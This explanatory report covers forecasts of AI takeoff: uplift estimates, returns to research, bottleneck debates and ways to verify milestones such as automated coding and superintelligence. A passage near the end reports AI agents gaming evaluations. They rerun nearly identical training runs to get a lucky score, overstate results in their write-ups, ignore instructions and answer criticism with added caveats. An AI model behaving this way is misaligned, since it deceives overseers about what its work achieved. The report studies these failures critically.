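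The revision responds to an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI causes roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI speedup of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The conversion appears to take 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. On the same basis, the ends of METR's range give speedups of 1.2 and 2.4, so the evidence is consistent with considerably slower or faster progress this year than the forecasters expect. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

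## Estimating the time from automated research to superintelligence

Modellers can use trends in time horizons, uplift and revenue to forecast progress up to the point where AI automates coding. They have no trend to extend beyond that point, because no AI has yet taken over its own development. Instead, they estimate how hard each further step is and how much AI would speed up the work. Most focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without needing more hardware.

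### Human working years divided by uplift

In their April 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long a company that has just built a superhuman coder (SC) would need to build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), then a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), then artificial superintelligence (ASI), if its researchers could not use the SC for research. They assumed that the company adds no researchers or chips and that no training run uses more compute than the SC's did. They then divided these human-only times by how much AI would speed up the research, a factor that rises during each step.

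| Step | Human-only years, median (80% interval) | Uplift at start and end | Calendar years, median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 (0.04 to 56) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 (0.01 to over 100) |

The human-only medians add up to 118 years, and in the median simulation AI gets through the whole path in about 13 months. At a constant uplift of 25, the 19 years from SAR to SIAR would take nine months, and at 250 they would take four weeks. The true figure lies in between because the uplift grows along the way. If it grows from U₁ to U₂ by the same factor with each equal share of the work,

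calendar years = human-only years × (1/U₁ − 1/U₂) / ln(U₂ / U₁)

For 19 years and an uplift growing from 25 to 250, the formula gives 0.30 years, or three and a half months. It gives 0.16 years for the last step.

### Where the human-only years came from

The four-year estimate for getting from SC to SAR combines four scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR, since people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for machines. They gave a 25% chance that the company would only need new training exercises that teach research skills, which would take about two years. In another 30% of cases, those exercises would also need far more compute than the SC did, so researchers would first spend about five years making training more efficient. In the remaining 30%, progress would depend on overcoming a scientific obstacle, such as an AI needing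 too many examples to learn from. They guessed that this would also take about five years, arguing that AI research had overcome many similar barriers in the past decade.

For the next step, they assumed that a company would have put in 10 research-years by the time AI matched its median researcher, and would need 5 more to match its best. Total effort would then have grown from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. A SIAR is two more such distances up, so effort has to grow by 1.5 twice more:

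15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years

The result depends heavily on the guess that the first distance takes 5 years. If it takes 10 years instead, effort has to double for each distance, and the step to SIAR takes 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the first distance was 1 to 25 years. Putting its endpoints into the formula gives 2.3 and 394 years, so uncertainty about this guess accounts for nearly all of the interval in the table.

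The step to ASI extends the same curve by one and a half times the distance from SAR to SIAR. With median inputs, this step takes about 80 years, and the simulation's median is 95 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the upper end of the range, a million years, was probably too high, though they could imagine software progress almost stopping if the company got no more chips.

Lifland told AXRP that the estimates of how many years the work would take humans alone were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask about them. Researchers can say how much a colleague's help speeds them up, but nobody has experience of doing research for 95 years with a fixed set of computers. Lifland extrapolated the later steps from Kokotajlo's rough ideas about the first one.

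The professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected slower progress. Their median was 0.55 years from SC to SAR and one year from SAR to SIAR, compared with 0.3 years for each in the simulation. Their human-only time for the second step was shorter, at 11.5 years instead of 19, so they must have expected much less help from AI. Dividing the median human-only time for that step by the median time with AI gives a rough average uplift of 12 for FutureSearch and 63 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

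### Guessing the uplifts

Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways the SC's fast, cheap coding could speed up research and guessed a range for each. Giving the most valuable project all the computers for a while might make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Running smaller experiments might speed it up by a further factor of 1.2 to 2, catching bugs and stopping failed runs early by another 1.2 to 2, and running more elaborate experiments by 1.1 to 1.5. They allowed for a slight loss because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Multiplying these guesses gave a speedup of 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

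The same approach gave an uplift of 417 for the SAR, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. They decided this was too high and tried two other methods.

One estimate starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast, so each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the compute would slow their work to 60% of its current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%, because work at leading AI companies uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Working 30 times as fast then gives about seven times the progress. (Their formula gives 26%, or nearly eight times the progress.) They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because the copies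 would be so alike, which gave 26 times the progress.

For the other method, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated in interviews how much faster AI would progress with 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times as fast and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to count only software progress, multiplied by the same 2.5 for skill, and got a speedup of 24.

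The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it seems, since both include the factor of 2.5 from Kokotajlo and Lifland's own survey of eight people. The interviews give a reason to distrust the estimate of 417. When the same five people estimated the speedup from each source separately, their answers multiplied to an average of 14, almost three times their direct answer. Splitting the question into parts seems to inflate the total, perhaps because the parts overlap. But the SC's uplift of 5 also comes from this method, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that this points towards a lower value.

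The uplifts for the last two milestones are extrapolated from the earlier ones. Extending them directly gives an uplift of about 4,400 for ASI, but the forecast uses 2,000 to allow for expected diminishing returns. Halving every uplift would double every calendar time, so a one-year takeoff would take two years. The human-only times are uncertain by much more than a factor of two.

### Whether each doubling comes faster

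AI that does all the research works faster as it improves, but further improvements become harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times research output doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) judge this from past progress in machine learning and computer science and the growth in research effort behind it.

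Suppose r is 2. Output then doubles whenever cumulative effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much additional effort as the last. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.41 / 2, or 71%, of the time. In general, the ratio of one doubling time to the previous one is

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress speeds up when b is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that r stays constant.

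| r | b | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 0.64 | 2.8 months |
| 1.56 | 0.78 | 4.2 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.79 | 1.2 | 26 months |

The AI Futures Project later calculated the values in the first two rows for different points in its April 2025 model. The medians in that model's forecast give nearly the same values. From SAR to SIAR, uplift grows tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, while effort grows from 15 to 34 research-years, or 1.2 doublings, so r is about 2.8. From SIAR to ASI, uplift doubles three times while effort grows from 34 to 129 research-years, or 1.92 doublings, so r is about 1.56.

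Kokotajlo and Lifland took their median of 4 for r from the step below SAR, where they expected a 50% increase in effort to raise research output fivefold. They therefore accounted for a steep fall in returns as AI improved, and still forecast that reaching ASI would take about a year.

### Research taste in place of human-only years

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 simulates research directly instead of starting from an estimate of how many years humans alone would take. Its fastest takeoffs come mostly from improving research taste, because scarce compute for experiments limits what better coding can add. Lifland recalled on the AXRP podcast that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast in the model. Better taste doesn't run into this limit as soon, because an AI with five times the taste gets five times as much out of every experiment on the same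 chips.

Two numbers determine whether taste alone can sustain an explosion. Making software ten times as efficient requires cumulative research to grow by β orders of magnitude, so a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The better software also has better taste, which raises research output by m orders of magnitude. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, and the ratio m / β plays the part of r:

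b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The AI Futures Project calls acceleration from taste alone a "taste-only singularity". With its median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, b is 1.2, so each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved, and no such singularity would occur. But b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% it is below 0.7, which makes the acceleration at least as fast as in the April model.

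Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. Nobody had measured this, so the group looked at how quickly AI had gone from ordinary to exceptional human performance on other tasks. Taste might improve more slowly, because it is harder to tell whether an experiment was well chosen than whether a chess move was.

The median case is close enough to the boundary between slowing down and speeding up that modest changes can move it across. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimate of the speed at which taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and his ratio of top to median human taste from 3.7 to 4, according to the AI Futures Project. With everything else left at the December medians, a rough calculation gives a b of about 1.07. Kokotajlo's estimate of 3 for the speed gives about 0.89, so the two forecasters' best guesses fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

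A simulation without a taste-only singularity can still reach ASI fairly soon, because the company keeps buying chips and its coding keeps improving. The April model did not include new chips, so a run with poor returns could stall for centuries. Adding chips made both very fast and very slow takeoffs less common. With Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Project got a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to ASI within a year. Lifland raised this to 30% in his own forecast. His median for this transition is two years, but he told AXRP that his 80th percentile is probably ten.

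Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecast of when coding will be automated. He also questions its tendency to pair early automation with fast takeoff. If automation comes late, companies will have built up enormous amounts of compute, which AI could use to improve extremely quickly.

### From research skill to everything else

The model dates Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and ASI using its rough conversion from research skill to general ability. Depending on the value of b, an error in that conversion can have little effect on the estimated dates or largely determine them.

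Suppose the first doubling of research output takes a month, and ASI needs 13 doublings where the modeller had assumed 10. The three extra doublings take six days if b is 0.78, but almost two years if b is 1.2. The conversion therefore barely affects the date of ASI in simulations with an explosion, but greatly affects it in the median case, unless new chips offset the slowdown.

### Years of progress instead of milestones

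In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ask how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, could happen in one year. This avoids having to place superintelligence on a scale. Their simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each working 30 times as fast. From then on, compute stays constant and research labour grows in proportion to software quality.

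Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would at first be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This is a little above Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 5 for a superhuman coder (SC) and well below their 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). A value between the two makes sense because the AI that Davidson and Houlden consider matches average researchers rather than the best. For r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, they start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. After adjustments, their median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

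They also estimate a ceiling on software efficiency. They assume that training the first such AI takes 10^28 FLOP, and estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. On these figures, AI would have to become 10,000 times as efficient at learning to match the brain. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, and for better data and learning methods than the brain has, they put the ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs above the starting point. In their model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches this ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 OOMs away, r falls below 1 after about 2 OOMs of improvement, and progress then starts to slow.

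They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. By their rough conversion, the AI 2027 forecast implied ten years' progress in 13 months, near the fast end of their range. Using their model to date ASI requires also estimating how many years' progress away it is, which is hard for the same reasons as choosing a threshold.

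In their model, Davidson and Houlden measure every improvement by the number of extra workers that would be equally useful, so an AI with brilliant ideas counts as a larger team of ordinary workers. The AI Futures Project objects to this unit and finds research taste a much more natural one. Measuring in workers also makes it harder to represent ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have had.

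Epoch AI's economic model, GATE, leaves much less room for an explosion. Investment pays for software research in GATE, so better AI doesn't speed up that research directly. By default, GATE also limits software efficiency to 10^4 times its 2025 level. The limit in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is 10^12, and Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's figure far too low. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year, the rate Kwa assumed for January 2026, it reaches GATE's limit in less than six years and Davidson's in about 17, without any acceleration from AI. Under GATE's limit, much of the possible improvement would then happen before AI could do all the research.

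### How long one trip round the loop takes

Until 2026, the AI Futures Model let a better algorithm improve AI as soon as someone found it, although in reality the company must first train a model with it. The August version simulates the leading company's training runs, and the AI Futures Project reports that this makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. One forecaster suspects other steps are still missing, so he gave every simulated takeoff a one-in-four chance of lasting at least six months. He also shortened many of the slowest takeoffs because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

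Davidson and Houlden had also tested the effect of leaving out retraining and found that it hardly mattered. Including retraining changed the chance of fitting three years' progress into one year from 56% to 57%. But they had assumed that the company halves the length of its training runs whenever the speed of software progress doubles. The company sacrifices some gains in ability by shortening the runs, and there is no minimum run length.

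Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this assumption is crucial. He calls the time taken by each pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". He proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Halving the generation time with each pass is fast enough, but generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are not, because their sum grows without limit.

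Suppose each generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from six months to about three weeks, but only four generations fit into two years, and capability is finite on any date. Most takeoff models assume continuous growth, so they can't be used to distinguish this pattern from growth that becomes infinite in a finite time.

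Ord's argument allows for a dramatic takeoff, and he doesn't think modellers literally expect infinity. In this example, capability still grows about 33,000-fold in two years. His result is more useful for setting a minimum time to ASI. If getting from a SAR to ASI takes four new generations and each takes at least two months, the total is at least eight months, whatever the value of b. In the April 2025 forecast, the median time from SIAR to ASI was about two months, which would have to include all the training and testing for that step. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, most training after the SC updates existing models instead of starting from scratch. That would shorten each generation, but it might also limit how much better each one could be.

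In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he still considers one a credible possibility.

### Bottlenecks

Critics often argue from Amdahl's law that research can't speed up very much. For example, if gathering data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't make it faster, research can speed up at most tenfold.

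Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only if researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half carrying them out, and AI can help only with the choosing. Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of two. But if AI chooses instantly, and chooses well enough that researchers learn four times as much from each experiment, they learn in 50 hours what used to take 400, an eightfold speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect AI-generated data to reduce the need for human data.

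Their reply works for any task that researchers do once per experiment, since better taste means fewer experiments. But Amdahl's law still applies to tasks that they must do once per new model, such as a long training run or a safety test, because choosing experiments well doesn't make those any shorter.

The other main objection is that progress comes mostly from compute. Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI think r is probably below or near 1 once a model accounts for the experiments and data that research needs. If r starts above 1, they expect it to fall soon, and they expect the explosion to improve software efficiency by less than a factor of ten. Some critics go further and argue that researchers find new algorithms largely because they have bigger computers to try them on.

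Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that compute matters a lot and say their estimates allow for it. They point out that companies pay their best researchers enormous salaries, which would be odd if only compute mattered. Their survey, which gave a sixfold gap between a company's best and median researchers, assumed that both had the same compute. They also note that models have kept improving with a fixed amount of compute, though some of that improvement comes from training small models to imitate large ones.

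This evidence shows that better researchers help at today's ratio of people to chips. A software explosion would involve far more labour on the same chips, and nobody has observed research under those conditions. Davidson and Houlden make what they call an important assumption, that labour can always substitute for compute to some extent. In their median case, doubling the labour makes research 23% faster however scarce compute is, so a million times as much labour would make it 63 times as fast. If experiments instead set a firm limit on the speedup, as they do for coding in the AI Futures Model, much of that gain disappears.

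Companies could respond by choosing research that needs fewer experiments. Partly for this reason, Lifland made his own takeoff forecast faster than the model's, according to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo suspects that the main limit might instead be steps that must happen one after another and that more compute can't shorten. He expected 2026 to bring little evidence that would settle how fast takeoff would be, and thought that disputes about how to model it mattered more than parameter values.

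## How anyone could tell that a milestone has been reached

In autumn 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had already passed a milestone the company had defined itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), capabilities must be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's own research work rather than more compute or other inputs.

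In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic then warned in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

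They disagreed even though METR had unusually good access. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main measurement, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. A threshold of 2 is near the middle of both ranges. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders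 can't narrow the estimate.

The condition about causes is even harder to check. METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration is a guess, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. When Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be far more capable than expected from the trend, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited human research, but would not publish the details.

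### Comparisons that never take place

Anthropic's threshold at least concerns the company's actual pace of progress. The Automated Coder (AC) milestone compares a company that has AI but no human coders with the same company with coders but no AI, while real companies have both. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) also have to outperform hypothetical people, such as a research staff made up entirely of top researchers.

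The definitions also concern what an AI could do, regardless of how a company uses it. A company with an AC might keep all its coders for the extra output, while another company might dismiss its coders to save money and accept slower progress. Staff numbers are therefore weak evidence of whether a company has an AC.

The first AI to reach a milestone will probably be one that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. METR (2026) points out in a July note that an acceleration in progress becomes visible only after a more capable model exists, so watching for one doesn't give earlier warning.

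### What a proper check would take

Verifying an AC would require a leading company to divide its projects at random. Human coders would work without AI on half of them, while AI would do all the coding on the rest, using its share of a budget of 5% of the company's compute. If the AI's projects advanced at least as fast over several months, across everything the company's coders do, the company would have an AC. No company has an obvious reason to run this experiment, because it would have to return half its projects to coding by hand. Its engineers may also be out of practice by then, which would make the AI look better than it would in the intended comparison.

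A SAR must pass the same test and also match top researchers' taste. A company could give its best researcher and the AI the same open problems and equal compute, then compare what each learned. Luck matters a lot in research, so one project would prove little. Even 12 wins out of 20 would be weak evidence, because an AI exactly as good as the researcher would win at least 12 about a quarter of the time. More projects would give stronger evidence but take up more of the researcher's time.

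An observer could in principle test part of the ASI definition by sampling remote jobs. An AI that can automate less than 95% of them has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at 59 jobs picked at random, so 59 successes would be good evidence that it can automate at least 95%. It is much harder to check whether an AI is as far above the best human as the definition requires. Events would eventually show how good its forecasts were, but for a legal strategy or a novel, people would have to measure how far the work exceeded anything they could do themselves. An observer could therefore confirm something like TED-AI, which only has to match top experts, long before anyone could confirm an ASI.

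Showing that an AI falls short of a milestone is much easier than showing that it has reached one. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, and found that none met the employee standard. Because these are fairly ordinary office tasks, this result is good evidence that the released models of late 2026 are not TED-AIs, although one employer's work could all fall within the 5% of jobs that a TED-AI may fail at.

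### Timing people with and without AI

The best-designed evidence about coding comes from METR's randomised trials. In the first, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. With the tools of early 2025, they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

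METR's later study found that developers were between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it (METR, 2026). METR thinks these figures are too low, because the developers most keen on AI were less willing to take part and participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI makes five of them ten times as fast and doesn't help with the others. Doing all ten with AI takes five and a half hours, an uplift of 1.8. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, METR measures an uplift of 1, meaning no speedup. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how long any one task took. METR (2026) concluded in its February progress report that newer models were giving a material speedup but that this trial design could no longer measure it reliably.

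A pilot from November 2026 avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This method could keep working as models improve, because nobody has to give up AI. However, it gives only the ratio between people's speeds with the two models. To get the full uplift, METR would have to multiply this ratio by the older model's uplift over no AI on the same kind of task, and people now refuse to help measure that uplift.

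In the two earlier trials, coders did some of the work without AI, which provides half of the AC comparison. None of the three trials had a group where AI worked without people, and none can show how well AI would handle the full range of a company's coding on 5% of its compute.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff give much higher figures. According to the AI Futures Project, the median answer was a coding uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and the geometric mean was 4 with Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to wunan on LessWrong, the median for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 was 2 and the mean was above 3 among heavy users.

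The figures of 1.25 and 4 aren't directly comparable. The September sample was 30 of the company's heaviest users of Claude Code, and later samples were different. The reported average also changed from a median to a geometric mean, which can be higher for the same answers. If five people answer 1, 1.5, 2, 8 and 30, the median is 2 but the geometric mean is 3.7.

It is also unclear what people meant by their answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it, and calls on Anthropic to say which kind of speedup it means. Someone who builds a chart in one hour instead of ten might report a tenfold gain, even if the chart was never worth ten hours, so METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value in its own survey in May. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report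 that month, and judged that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its wording and people's difficulty in judging their own speed.

The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their estimate of 4 would correspond to a true uplift of about 2.7, though they could be better or worse judges than those developers. Even a true coding uplift of 4 would be well below the 20 or so that the AI Futures Project associates with an AC. The surveys also don't show whether Claude could finish the work without its users.

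### Who writes the code and who leads the research

Company records don't depend on people's memory. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports from Anthropic's October securities filing that engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. The filing also states that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

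These figures bear on the requirement that AI replace the *entire* coding staff. An AI that writes 90% of the code may still be far from meeting it, because coders also direct and review that work. If Anthropic's coders left, its AI might carry on almost as well or stop within days, and the 90% figure is consistent with either outcome.

More code also doesn't mean proportionally more research. In a July note on an earlier eightfold increase in code at Anthropic, METR (2026) uses a standard formula from economics. Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, g the number of times as much code they now produce in an hour of coding, and σ how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. Then

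research uplift = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, this reduces to Amdahl's law. For other values, researchers also change how much time they spend on coding, so total code grows by a factor of g^σ × uplift^(1−σ). The table combines the two formulas for researchers who used to spend half their time coding and assumes that the new code is as useful as the old.

| Increase in code | Uplift if code substitutes poorly (σ = 0.5) | Moderately (σ = 1) | Well (σ = 2) |
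|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 45 times | 3.7 | 6.7 | 12 |

Eight times as much code implies an uplift a little below 3, whatever the value of σ. At 45 times as much, the uplift depends mostly on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research. So as AI writes more code, the amount of code becomes a worse measure of how much faster research is going.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This is closer to what a SAR must do, since leading a project involves choosing what to try next. But people supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. It also doesn't measure whether Claude's choices were as good as a top researcher's. A company might hand over its most routine projects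 first, so the work Claude led could require much less skill than the rest.

An outside list of tasks would make such shares easier to compare between companies. Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch AI's judgement, and outsiders would still have to guess about tasks that companies do in private.

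### Letting AI do the research alone

Other tests remove the human collaborators, as the AC and SAR definitions both require. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO.

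GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results. A company with no human researchers would have nobody to catch this behavior, so it counts against full replacement as much as the low scores do.

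The result is relevant to research taste and the ability to work without people, and it is strong evidence that neither model was a SAR. The 15% and 2% figures don't measure the models' ability as a share of a researcher's, because Epoch AI picked a method that had already succeeded and no human team attempted the task from scratch with the same computing budget. Many good researchers might also have failed to find anything as useful as SDPO. The test doesn't cover unreleased models, and it soon becomes less reliable. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but even so the newer models did not match the original.

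Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute for each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but these graders rejected both studies. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, the agents stuck with unpromising approaches, ignored some instructions and answered criticism by adding caveats.

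The agents also managed their resources badly. R&D World reports that one stopped seven hours early, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. Another spent its full $3,000 budget in a little over two days and could do nothing with the remaining 100 hours. Nearly all the same problems appeared when the team repeated one experiment with different supporting software and a stronger version of GPT-5.6 Sol, although two thirds of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had thought inadequate software could explain a failure.

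The completed engineering is some of the most direct evidence for the AC, because no human coder took part. But two six-day projects are far from maintaining a leading company's software, and the study didn't compare the agents' speed with that of human coders. The rejections are evidence against the SAR, at least for the models of July 2026. The graders may have been strict because they were judging rivals to their own papers, but the agents' failures to change course look real regardless.

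### Questions that a forecasting site can settle

Forecasting sites need questions that a moderator can answer with yes, no or a date, so they tend to replace hypothetical comparisons with public tests. Metaculus, one of the largest sites, opened a question in 2020 on when the first general AI would arrive. As originally worded, it requires a single system to do four things:

- pass as human in a two-hour conversation that can include images and sound
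- assemble a complicated model car
- average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

Anyone with access to the system could check all this within weeks. None of the tests involves choosing an experiment, maintaining a large program or working on one project for months, so an AI could pass them all and still be far from an AC. The criteria would also exclude an AI that replaced every researcher at a company but had no robot able to build the car.

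Metaculus also has a question on the time from a weaker form of general AI to superintelligence. It defines a superintelligent AI as one that can do anything people could do in 2021, including physical work, at least as well as the best of them. The AI Futures Project's definition of ASI covers only cognitive tasks but requires more than matching the best human, so forecasts for the two can't be compared directly.

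Small differences in wording can greatly change even experts' forecasts. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. An AI that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first.

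Some questions instead depend on what AI companies report about themselves. FutureSearch gave about a 31% chance that a company would report crossing an automated-research threshold before the end of 2027. It noted that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both relevant levels as not reached. These questions are the easiest to settle, because someone only has to read the report, but the answer depends on what the company chooses to publish. Based on Anthropic's public report in August, the answer for its factor-of-2 threshold would have been no, although the private version described yes as plausible.

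## Checking forecasts against what happened

People have used computing power to forecast human-level AI since at least 1988, and the earliest predicted date has passed. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, worked out when computers would match it, and predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000 and predicted AGI for the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

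Most of the milestone dates in newer models are still in the future, but forecasters can test parts of a forecast before then. They can check whether inputs such as compute growth matched the modeller's assumptions and, if not, rerun the model with the actual figures. They can also compare the model's predictions for the years before the milestone with what happened.

### Forecasting from the human brain

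Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report was the main forecast of this kind before Davidson's, which built on it. Cotra asked when AI would become "transformative", meaning that it changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains her method. She estimated how much compute the brain uses, and then how much it would take to train a neural network that uses the same amount. She assumed that this training requirement would fall as algorithms improved, while the compute a company could afford would rise as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. She forecast that transformative AI would arrive when a company could afford the required compute.

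The training requirement was very uncertain, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, or "anchors". They ranged from about 10^28 FLOP, based on the computation a brain does while a person grows up, to about 10^41, based on all the computation animals' brains did during evolution. The guesses in between depended partly on how far ahead an AI must learn to plan. Learning from tasks that last seconds might take 10^31 FLOP, compared with 10^38 for tasks that last years. The resulting median date was about 2050.

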